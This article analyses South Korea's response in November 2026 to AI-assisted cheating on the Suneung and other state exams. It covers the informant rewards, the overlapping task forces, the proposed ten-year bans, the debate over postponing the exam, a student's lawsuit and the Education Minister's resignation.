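The presidential office had been considering ways to encourage tip-offs since its emergency meeting on 15 November, inews24 reported. Lee put a figure on the idea two days later. He also asked for lighter punishment for cheats who report their accomplices. The amount changed several times over the following week:

| Date | Announced by | Reward |
|---|---|---|
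| 17 November | President Lee | At least 100 million won (about $75,000) |
| 18 November, evening | Prime Minister's office | Up to 100 million won for a report that proves correct |
| 21 November | President Lee, on X | At least 100 million won per case, rising with the number of cheats |
| 23 November | Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission | 100 million won for each cheat exposed, up to 500 million won |

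The Prime Minister's office had wrongly described Lee's minimum as a maximum. Lee corrected this in his post of 21 November, which inews24 quoted, and said exam cheating was as serious a crime as corruption by public officials.

The commission, which handles corruption complaints and protects whistleblowers, then capped the reward at 500 million won, a limit Lee had not mentioned. Someone who exposes a ring of five cheats could receive the full amount. According to 이 (2026), in *권익위, 수능 부정행위 신고 포상금 '최대 5억' 지급*, the commission is taking reports about the Suneung from 20 November 2026 to 19 January 2027.

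The reward did not need a new law, and the commission announced the terms without a vote in the National Assembly. It probably added the exam reward to its existing scheme for whistleblowers, which has the same ceiling of 500 million won.

The promised leniency is harder to grant by administrative order. Korean courts can already reduce the sentence of an offender who confesses, but they don't have to. The exam ban is a separate penalty, which the bill before the Assembly appears to fix at ten years for serious cases. Unless lawmakers add an exception, a student who cheated and reported four others could receive 400 million won but still be barred from the Suneung until 2037.

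No outlet appears to have reported a payment by 5 December, when the reporting period still had more than six weeks to run.

### Other South Korean rewards

South Korea pays informants in two main ways. Compensation (*bosanggeum*) is a share of the money the state recovers because of a report. An award (*posanggeum*), such as the exam reward, does not depend on recovering money.

The largest sums on offer are compensation. In September 2025 the commission invited reports of research-fund fraud and offered up to 3 billion won (about $2.25 million), according to *2025년 「연구개발비 부정수급 집중신고기간」 운영* (2025), a notice from UNIST, a science university in Ulsan. Ju reported in *Busan Metropolitan Office of Education to Award 100 Million KRW* that the Busan education office offered up to 100 million won for reports of misconduct in education. That scheme was based on a local ordinance, so the city council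 had to approve the increase.

Actual payments are usually far below these ceilings. Financial News' *How much can you get for public interest reporting?* (2025) reported that the commission paid 44 informants about 650 million won in the second quarter of 2025, an average of just under 15 million won (about $11,000) each. Their reports led public bodies to recover about 6.5 billion won.

The minimum reward for exposing one exam cheat is therefore nearly seven times the average payment in that quarter. The state also recovers no money when it voids an exam result, so the whole reward is a net cost. Supporters can reply that cheating harms other candidates in ways that can't be measured in money, and that a few large rewards would cost less than the 40 billion won the Education Ministry wanted for detection equipment.

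### Who would report, and whom

The offer to accomplices works like the leniency competition authorities give to members of a price-fixing cartel. Each member knows that the others can gain by confessing first, so the group is harder to hold together. The offer suits group schemes like the one in Gwangju in 2004.

AI makes such accomplices less necessary, because a candidate with a camera, a phone and an AI model can get answers without a helper outside the exam room. A candidate who cheats alone has no accomplice to report him, though relatives, flatmates and equipment sellers may still know something. inews24 reported that the Prime Minister's office also promised to investigate businesses that knowingly sold devices for cheating, along with their customers, which could give sellers a reason to talk.

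The terms could also let the organiser of a ring report the other members and be paid for each of them. To prevent this, the commission would need to exclude organisers or at least reduce their payment.

Candidates and parents immediately objected to the plan, fearing that people would abuse the reward and that it would cause confusion in exam rooms, Insight reported. Its headline described an imagined emergency alert during the English listening test and a race to claim 100 million won. The commission opened its reporting period the day after the exam, which removed most of the reason to interrupt a test in 2026, but in later years candidates will know about the reward beforehand.

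False reports are a more lasting problem. The government pays only if it confirms the cheating, so an invented story should earn nothing. But reporting takes little effort, and even a small chance of 100 million won may tempt someone to report a classmate on a weak suspicion. Under the Criminal Act, knowingly making a false accusation to get someone punished carries up to ten years in prison. The law does not punish honest mistakes, and most reports about a surprisingly good score would probably be honest mistakes.

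The timing makes this more likely. Candidates normally receive their results in the second week of December, which leaves more than a month of the reporting period for them to compare scores. An innocent candidate may then have to explain an improved score to investigators. The authorities could reduce the harm by requiring evidence beyond a high score, such as a witness or a message, before they question anyone.

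The opposition also criticised the reward. At the briefing on 18 November, Park Sung-joon replied that the President had proposed it because the situation was so grave. He told the opposition to offer alternatives that would calm the public, inews24 reported. He did not address the risk of abuse. The People Power Party had announced an alternative the day before, its special act on exam cheating, but the act was mainly meant to punish cheats, while the reward was meant to find them.

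### Five bodies with overlapping work

By early December the presidential office, the government and the Democratic Party had set up five bodies to deal with exam cheating:

| Body | Head | Start | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential office task force | Lim Kwang-hyun, Lee's chief of staff | First met 16 November | The Suneung, then long-term reform of state exams |
| Government task force on Suneung cheating | Prime Minister Han Seong-sook | First met 20 November | Finding people who cheated in the Suneung |
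| Government task force on the fairness of state exams | Han Seong-sook | First met 24 November | Qualification exams, the Suneung and recruitment exams |
| Democratic Party floor task force | Ko Min-jung | Announced 24 November | Passing the ten-year Suneung ban |
| Democratic Party special committee | Kim Jeong-ho | First met 3 December | AI cheating in all state exams |

At the consultation, officials had described a single government task force that would deal with Suneung cheating to make state exams fair. The government instead split the work between two task forces. One reviews the 19 November exam, using the signal records and the police, while the other redesigns the system. Yi reported that Han announced the redesign task force at the first meeting of the review task force.

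Ko Min-jung's task force and the special committee are also separate bodies. Park announced the special committee on 18 November as the party's counterpart to the government task force. Six days later, floor leader Han Byung-do, who manages the party's lawmakers in the Assembly, announced Ko's group and gave it the Higher Education Act bill as its first job. But Han said Ko's group would also discuss hiring and licensing exams, inews24 reported, and the special committee covers those too.

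### Lee's call for an overhaul

At its emergency meeting on 15 November, the presidential office ordered a review of national qualification exams and closer supervision of the Suneung. The government focused mostly on the Suneung for the next four days. The presidential task force put its staff on emergency duty until exam day but already planned to reform the whole system afterwards, according to 문 (2026), in *靑, 'AI 부정행위 비상 대응 TF' 구성…수능일까지 비상 근무*.

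On 20 November, Lee told his senior aides to overhaul the state exam system "from A to Z" and to protect every exam and assessment in the public and private sectors. He asked them to study foreign responses, new technology, expert proposals and suggestions from the public. He also wanted past cheating investigated and told officials not to skimp on money or staff. According to inews24, he argued that AI cheating threatens the basic order of society because South Korea distributes many opportunities through open exams.

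The rules for high school exams soon changed as a result. *Korea to raise ban for AI cheaters on licensing exams* (Jung, 2026) reports that, from the 2026 final exams, a pupil who cheats with a smart device gets zero in every subject tested that day instead of only one. Schools were also to use metal detectors, switch off their Wi-Fi and encourage pupils to wear clothes without buttons.

### First decisions of the task force and the special committee

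The task force on state exams made its first plans on 24 November. The Electronic Times listed these measures:

- holding exams in the state's own test centres where possible
- radio detectors, security gates and surveillance cameras in rented buildings
- better technology for finding smart glasses and miniature cameras
- many more proctors with training in AI devices, and less personal liability for them
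- exam papers that AI cannot solve

Permanent test centres would make special equipment easier to afford, since each centre can hold many exams a year.

The plan for papers that AI cannot solve is much less convincing. The top scorer in the tax accountant exam had already achieved a nearly perfect first-stage result with help from AI. A written question too hard for a current model would probably be too hard for most candidates as well. The government might do better to use paper or print that a camera cannot read clearly, but candidates with poor eyesight would need another version.

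Han Seong-sook also told each ministry to investigate suspected cheating in its past exams. People caught cheating would lose their licences and face prosecution, and a ban from one exam would extend to similar ones, 이데일리 reported. The tax accountant case shows why the wider ban matters, because the same man admitted cheating in the accountancy exam, which is governed by a separate law. Han was also considering merging similar exams, which would leave fewer exams to monitor.

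The party's special committee held its first meeting on 3 December with the labour, education and science ministries. The committee decided to analyse suspected cases and abnormal scores across the state exams and to promote technology for detecting smart devices, according to the Segye Ilbo. It was also considering a ten-year ban on taking state exams and cooperation with other countries, according to 이데일리's *국가시험도 10년 응시제한 검토... 與 'AI 부정시험 근절 특위' 가동* (2026).

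In practice, the committee can agree with the ministries on bills and budgets that the party will then support, but it cannot obtain candidates' scores on its own authority or order a ministry to buy equipment. The agencies that run the exams will have to do the analysis, and they will need other evidence before they can cancel anyone's pass.

### Why the existing ban is three years in some reports and five in others

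Both figures are correct, because different laws cover different exams:

| Exam | Existing ban for cheating |
|---|---|
| Suneung | One year |
| National technical qualifications, such as engineering certificates | Three years |
| Tax accountant exam | Five years |

The three-year ban that the government briefly planned for the Suneung is a separate matter.

On the morning of 24 November, a few hours before the first reports from Han's task force meeting, the Labour Ministry announced that it would raise the ban for technical qualifications from three years to ten. It also planned a maximum prison sentence of five years, more than double the existing limit. Both changes need an act of the National Assembly.

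The longer sentence would make less difference than it seems to, because prosecutors can already charge a candidate who cheats with obstruction of business, which carries up to five years. A specific offence would still make their work easier if it didn't require them to prove that the candidate had obstructed the exam agency.

The ministry's plan, as Jung described it, also leaves out the tax accountant exam, which started the affair. It is a professional exam with its own act, so changing the rules for technical qualifications would not alter its five-year ban. The wider ban that the special committee was considering could cover the exam, but the Assembly might have to amend many separate laws or pass one act that overrides them.

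The ministry can make its other changes without a new law. It will publish the top two candidates' scores in an exam, and the average and spread of marks in each subject. Regular publication would let outsiders make the kind of comparison that exposed the top scorer in the tax accountant exam, but it would also put honest top scorers under suspicion. The authorities plan to have more advanced detectors and surveillance cameras in place by the end of June 2027.

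The first exam under stricter supervision was the licensing exam for security instructors on Saturday 21 November. There were extra proctors, and they checked electronic devices more carefully and used phone apps that detect Bluetooth signals. They found six violations among 11,554 candidates, or one for every 1,926. In the Suneung two days earlier, the rate for violations of all kinds was one per 1,164. Jung did not report what the six violations were, so the figure does not show how many, if any, involved AI.

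### Proposals to change the exam's format

Some critics wanted to change the exam instead of guarding it more closely. In August, before the tax accountant case, the National Education Commission, a state body that plans long-term education policy, had given Lee proposals. It suggested considering written answers and essays in the Suneung, and absolute grading, which measures candidates against a fixed standard instead of against each other. Lee's call for an overhaul had given these ideas new momentum, according to *AI cheating puts Korea's decades-old exam system under scrutiny* (Jung, 2026).

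Essay exams would not prevent cheating with AI. Moon Hyung-nam, president of the Korea AI Education Association, pointed out that AI models can both choose answers and write essays. Yonsei University and the University of Seoul had both caught candidates with AI glasses in their essay exams in October.

Song Ki-chang, an education scholar, added that it would be virtually impossible to mark essays from so many candidates by hand, and that AI markers would favour conventional answers. He overstated the difficulty of marking by hand. About 2,300 markers could finish one essay per candidate in a 40-hour week, with two people each spending five minutes on every essay. China's university entrance exam, which has more than 13 million candidates, includes an essay. Fairness is the harder problem, because a small difference between two markers could decide who gets a university place.

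Under absolute grading, a cheat's high score would no longer lower other people's grades. But popular universities would still have limited places, so a cheat could still take one from an honest candidate.

A more radical proposal would make the Suneung a basic qualification and let universities choose students by their own methods. At the People Power Party's hearing on 23 November, a parent compared this to the written test for a driving licence. She argued that people do not stake everything on cheating in that test, because they still have to pass a practical one. inews24 reported that she would keep secure test centres for subjects such as medicine and law. The head of an alternative school preferred projects, presentations and in-person questioning.

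These methods make it harder for candidates to pass off an AI model's answer as their own, especially if an examiner can ask follow-up questions. They also take far more staff time per candidate. If each university held its own exam, families might spend even more on private tutoring, and each university would have to keep devices out of its exam rooms. Kyung Hee University was already doing this on 21 November, when it gave essay exam candidates disposable aprons to wear over their clothes.

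## The dispute over the government's handling

The Korea Herald published Son's report on the meeting on 18 November, a few hours after the press briefing. Its headline described the crackdown as a test for the ruling bloc. Son called the meeting "last-minute" and the measures "improvised", and wrote that a recent case had raised doubts about the government's ability to keep the exam fair.

The plan can fairly be called improvised, because the authorities added rules on each of the last three days before the exam. They announced the glasses checks on 16 November and most of the other measures on the 17th. On the 18th they banned candidates from bringing their own marking pens, correction tape, erasers and mechanical pencil leads, all previously allowed.

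Jung reported that newly assigned proctors took a hastily arranged online course the day before the exam. The doubts about fairness are harder to judge, because nobody knows how many cheaters went undetected.

### The charge of a late response

Jang Dong-hyuk, the People Power Party's leader, wrote on Facebook on the morning of 16 November that candidates were in a panic three days before the exam and that the government in effect had no plan. He argued that detecting smart glasses would not be enough, because the top scorer in the tax accountant exam had used a miniature camera. Jang also predicted confusion at the test sites and a series of lawsuits afterwards, according to Pressian.

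His party's policy chief, Lim Lee-ja, said the next day that supervisors had been catching candidates with AI devices in state qualification exams since May, yet the government had produced only stopgaps, two days before the Suneung. She also complained that the Prime Minister's address that afternoon did not explain or apologise for the failure of supervision in the tax accountant exam, inews24 reported. The Prime Minister had not apologised, although the agency that ran the exam had done so on 15 November.

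The ruling bloc answered that it was doing everything it could. The Korea Times reported that Han Seong-sook had promised on 16 November to mobilise "all national capabilities". At the briefing on 18 November, Park Sung-joon told the opposition to offer alternatives.

The opposition had some plans for preventing cheating, including its special act and one lawmaker's proposal to stop AI models from answering exam questions during the test. On 23 November it was still working on others, according to inews24.

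Lim's complaint was about the previous six months, which the promise of an all-out effort does not address. Officials could not have known about the tax accountant case until the confession, but the glasses found in May already combined a hidden camera with an AI model. The Education Ministry responded by banning the glasses and telling proctors to watch for them. It did not train specialists in other devices or arrange to find hidden phones until the last week.

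A speaker named Hong, who writes mock exam questions and Suneung study books, made the same criticism at the People Power Party's hearing on 23 November. He added that any government's education authorities should have prepared in advance. inews24 reported that Hong also thought officials missed the moment to act because, once the opposition had raised the idea of a postponement, they stressed stability to avoid spreading anxiety. The dates do not support this second point very well, since most of the lost time came before Jang made his call. He made it one day after the confession, and the Prime Minister announced her package the next day.

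### Jang's call for a postponement

Jang wrote that the government should consider postponing the exam if it had no reliable measures to reassure candidates, and that it must not push ahead with an exam whose fairness it could not guarantee.

The idea of postponing the exam found little support in his own party, Pressian concluded. Park Sung-hoon, the party's chief spokesman, told reporters the same day that postponement was not its official position. He said the party's lawmakers would have to agree to adopt it, and they had not discussed it that far. Lee In-seon, the party's senior member on the education committee, told Choi Kyo-jin at that day's committee meeting that her side saw no way to delay the exam now. She asked him to do everything people could do this year, even if detection technology had to wait until next year.

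Choi told lawmakers that a delay could cause even greater confusion. Officials were also worried about leaks, because the question papers were already on their way to the test sites, according to The Korea Herald's *Student challenges gov't decision to hold CSAT as scheduled* (2026).

The government had postponed the exam twice in the previous decade. In 2017 a magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck Pohang on the afternoon before the exam and damaged schools due to serve as test sites. The Education Ministry first said the exam would go ahead, then postponed it by a week that evening. In 2020 the pandemic delayed the start of the school year, and the ministry announced in March that the November exam would take place two weeks late.

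| | 2017 | 2020 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Earthquake damage | Late start to the school year | Fear of cheating with AI |
| Notice given | About 12 hours | About eight months | Three days at most |
| Length of delay | One week | Two weeks | About a week, in a student's court application |
| Use of the extra time | Inspecting and replacing damaged test sites | Making up lost teaching | Preparing stronger checks |

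The 2017 delay weakens the government's argument about leaks. The papers had already reached the local exam districts when the earthquake struck, and police guarded them for an extra week with no known leak. The 2017 case also shows that the exam can be delayed at very short notice, though universities had to move their own essay exams and interviews as well. In 2026 some of those were only days away. Kyung Hee University, for example, held its essay exam on 21 November.

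The precedents give Jang less support on what a delay could achieve. In 2017 officials knew which buildings were unsafe and could replace them within a week. The 2020 decision came early enough for schools, universities and candidates to plan around it. In November 2026 officials could not pinpoint and fix AI cheating that quickly, and it was too late for that kind of planning.

An extra week would have fixed some of the practical problems. Proctors could have had proper training and perhaps a rehearsal, and candidates would have had time to learn which pens and erasers they could bring. The timetable could also have been revised for teachers who complained that they had to fit more checks into the same schedule.

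A week's delay would probably not have provided better detectors, since the ministry was still estimating the cost of the equipment after the exam. It would not have put the ten-year ban into law either, because the bill did not leave the education committee until 2 December. Even a two-week delay, as in 2020, would have moved the exam only to 3 December, before any reported final vote. The Assembly might have moved faster if the exam had depended on the bill, but it would have had to pass a disputed clause very quickly.

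Delaying the exam by a week would have prolonged the wait for more than half a million candidates and given cheats time to adapt to checks they had read about in the news. By 16 November, therefore, the government was probably right to keep the date. A delay decided months ahead, like the one in 2020, might have helped, but with that much time the ministry could have prepared the checks without moving the exam.

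Jang said at the hearing on 23 November that technology and the cheating methods based on it always stay ahead of the state's countermeasures, inews24 reported. If that is right, waiting a week would not have allowed the government to guarantee fairness either.

### A student goes to court

Ahn Min-jun, an 18-year-old in his last year of high school, tried to stop the exam by filing a constitutional complaint on 17 November. Such a complaint lets a person ask the Constitutional Court to strike down an act of the state that violates their basic rights. He asked the court to revoke both the choice of 19 November as the exam date and the ministry's decision to keep that date.

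Ahn argued that holding the exam without an effective system against sophisticated cheating violated candidates' right to compete fairly. He also asked for an injunction suspending the exam date until the court ruled, The Korea Herald reported.

He filed a second case at the Seoul Administrative Court, against the Education Ministry and the Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation. He asked the court to declare the exam date invalid and to suspend the exam until midnight on 25 November, according to 서울신문's *고3 수험생, AI 컨닝 우려에 “수능 연기해 달라” 행정소송 제기* (2026).

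The Constitutional Court normally accepts a complaint only from someone who has exhausted other legal remedies. Ahn had gone to that court first, so the two cases may have been a way around this obstacle. Newspim reported on the afternoon of the 18th that lawyers thought the courts would probably dismiss both requests without considering their merits.

The Administrative Court did examine the request for a suspension, and rejected it that day. 서울신문's *고3 수험생 ‘수능 연기’ 집행정지, 법원서 기각* (2026) carried the decision at 17:25, about fifteen hours before the first emergency alert. Pressian gave the court's two reasons:

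- Ahn had not shown well enough that he would suffer harm that could not be repaired, or that there was an urgent need to prevent it.
- Suspending the exam date could seriously affect the public welfare.

These are the usual tests for suspending an official decision in South Korea, and an applicant has to pass both. The first was especially hard for Ahn. He feared that unknown people might cheat and push him down the rankings, but on the evening before the exam he could not show that this would happen. The second reason was close to the government's argument about disrupting admissions.

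The judges decided only that Ahn had not justified stopping the exam at such short notice. They did not rule on whether the government's precautions were adequate.

이데일리 reported that the Constitutional Court was unlikely to decide before the exam. The court did not stop the exam, and no outlet appears to have reported a ruling by 5 December. The request for an injunction lost its purpose once the exam had taken place. If the court accepts the complaint, it could still rule on it, because it sometimes rules on past events when the same problem is likely to recur.

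### Choi Kyo-jin's remarks to the education committee

The Education Minister considerably damaged the government's case on 16 November. When the education committee asked whether he was confident he could prevent AI cheating, he replied, "Perhaps because of my age, I don't think I could."

Choi's reference to his age suggests that he meant his own ability to recognise the devices. If so, he agreed with most of the teachers surveyed in October, who had said AI glasses were hard to identify. But the lawmakers were questioning him as the minister in charge of the exam, and Jung reported that his answer raised doubts about whether the ministry could do the job.

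The minister's doubt that he could stop cheating also clashed with the rest of his message to candidates. At the same meeting, Choi promised to inspect every pair of glasses and opposed postponing Thursday's exam.

Kim Min-seok of the ruling party called the remark a mistake on 17 November and said Choi should have corrected it quickly, according to a headline in Pressian.

That morning Lee Jong-bae, a former Seoul city councillor for the People Power Party, filed a criminal complaint against Choi with the Seoul police for dereliction of duty. He argued that the minister knew the limits of the existing supervision and "consciously abandoned his duty" by failing to take effective steps such as postponing the exam. He also said the government could have installed radio detectors in the exam rooms, according to The Korea Times' *Complaint filed against education minister for dereliction of duty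 over AI cheating* (2026).

The word "consciously" matters to the complaint because South Korean courts do not convict officials of dereliction of duty, which carries up to a year in prison, merely for doing their work badly or too late. A prosecutor would have to show that Choi deliberately abandoned his duties. He had ordered new checks, even if late, so the complaint looks weak. Lee In-seon, from the complainant's own party, had also told Choi that the complaint's main example of an effective step was no longer possible.

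### The dismissal motion

At her press conference on 17 November, Lim Lee-ja said that as soon as the exam was over, the People Power Party would ask the National Assembly to recommend dismissing both Han and Choi. If President Lee Jae Myung refused, the party would start impeachment proceedings. She said she would first consult the party's floor leaders.

The motion was also part of a wider fight between the parties that had nothing to do with AI. Earlier that day, Han had chaired the cabinet meeting that approved a law creating a special prosecutor for cases of allegedly fabricated indictments. The opposition regards the law as a shield for the President. Lim said the government had moved like lightning to protect him but had done nothing for exam candidates, inews24 reported.

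Such a motion can be proposed by one third of all members of the Assembly, or 100 of 300, but needs the votes of a majority of all members, or 151, to pass. The People Power Party won 108 seats at the 2024 election, so unless its numbers had changed greatly, it could propose the motion alone but needed about 40 votes from other members to pass it.

The President can also ignore a motion that passes. In September 2023 the Assembly, where the Democratic Party held a majority, recommended dismissing Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, but President Yoon Suk Yeol kept him in office.

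Impeachment does bind the government, because it suspends the official until the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove them. It needs the same majority as a dismissal motion, and also a serious breach of the constitution or the law. In 2023 the court refused to remove the interior minister over the Itaewon crowd crush, in which 159 people died. Given that ruling, issuing exam rules late would be very weak grounds for impeachment.

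### Choi's resignation

Choi left before the Assembly had to vote on him. Asked whether he would step down, he said he would have to if the person who appointed him told him to. Insight, which published the reply early on Sunday 22 November, accused him of passing the decision to the President. The People Power Party told him to resign voluntarily.

Later that morning the Education Ministry released Choi's resignation statement. He said late changes to the preparations had caused inconvenience, especially to candidates, and that he felt responsible now that the exam was over. President Lee accepted the resignation within about an hour.

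Pressian described this as effectively a dismissal, and Jung reported speculation that it was one. The speed of the acceptance and Choi's earlier answer both suggest this, but neither shows who initiated the departure. The President's spokesperson, Kang Yu-jung, said only that the appointment of a successor would follow the established procedures.

Choi took responsibility for the confusion over the rules, but not for any cheating that the ministry had failed to stop. The exam agency in the tax accountant case answers to the Labour Ministry, so Choi was not responsible for that failure. Lee told Prime Minister Han to oversee the remaining work on the Suneung, which put her in charge of following up a package she had announced herself.

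Vice Minister Choi Eun-ok took over as acting minister. Two days later she presented the stricter rules for school exams, which also cover pupils who merely possess a smart device, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea toughens school exam rules after smart-device cheating scandal* (2026).

### The opposition turns to Han and the President

At a People Power Party leadership meeting on 23 November, Jang called the resignation "cutting off the tail", a Korean expression for sacrificing a subordinate to protect those above. He and the party's floor leader, Jeong Jeom-sik, demanded that the President apologise to the public in person.

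Jeong said that removing Han was more urgent than removing Choi had been, and called her a scarecrow. He said the President interfered in every small matter and scolded ministers at televised cabinet meetings, so they ignored anything he had not told them to do. Unless that changed, he warned, there would be a second and third crisis like this one, Pressian reported.

The events of November give this theory limited support. The President himself added the disclosure duty, the reward and the extra alerts while at a summit abroad. But Han had announced most of the measures a few hours earlier, and Kim Min-seok had been the first to propose the ten-year ban. The theory better fits the months from May to November, when ministries had warnings but no urgent order from the top. Even then, officials may instead have thought that banning the glasses was enough.

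Jang cited the 111 device cases from exam day and said candidates feared that many more cheats had escaped, according to inews24. His figure is correct but sounds worse than it is, since the ministry suspected only five of those people of using a device to cheat. The candidates' fear is reasonable, but the number of people caught does not measure how many escaped.

He concluded that a government unable to run one state exam properly was unfit to govern. Pressian reported the demand for Han's removal, but neither it nor inews24 reported that the party had filed a motion in the Assembly.

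### Agreement on harsher penalties

The two parties were much closer on punishment than their language suggested. 김 reported that on 16 November, the day Jang attacked the government's plans, Kim Min-seok said honest people must never suffer because of cheats and promised drastically tougher sanctions. The opposition announced its own ten-year ban the following afternoon.

The opposition's proposal was harsher. Lim said it would ban cheats from all civil service recruitment and state qualification exams for ten years. She also wanted to punish failed attempts and confiscate the equipment and any profits, according to Pressian. She proposed a maximum prison sentence of five years, the same as for the existing obstruction offences.

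These plans are hard to reconcile with Jang's accusation on 23 November that the government was threatening candidates as if tougher punishment were a cure-all. Six days earlier, his own policy chief had called the government's measures inadequate and promised heavier punishment.

The agreement made the ten-year ban easier to pass. The parties argued over which of them had acted too slowly and which would punish cheats more severely, so neither had much reason to object that ten years was too long for a teenager. On 2 December the bill passed an education committee chaired by an opposition lawmaker.
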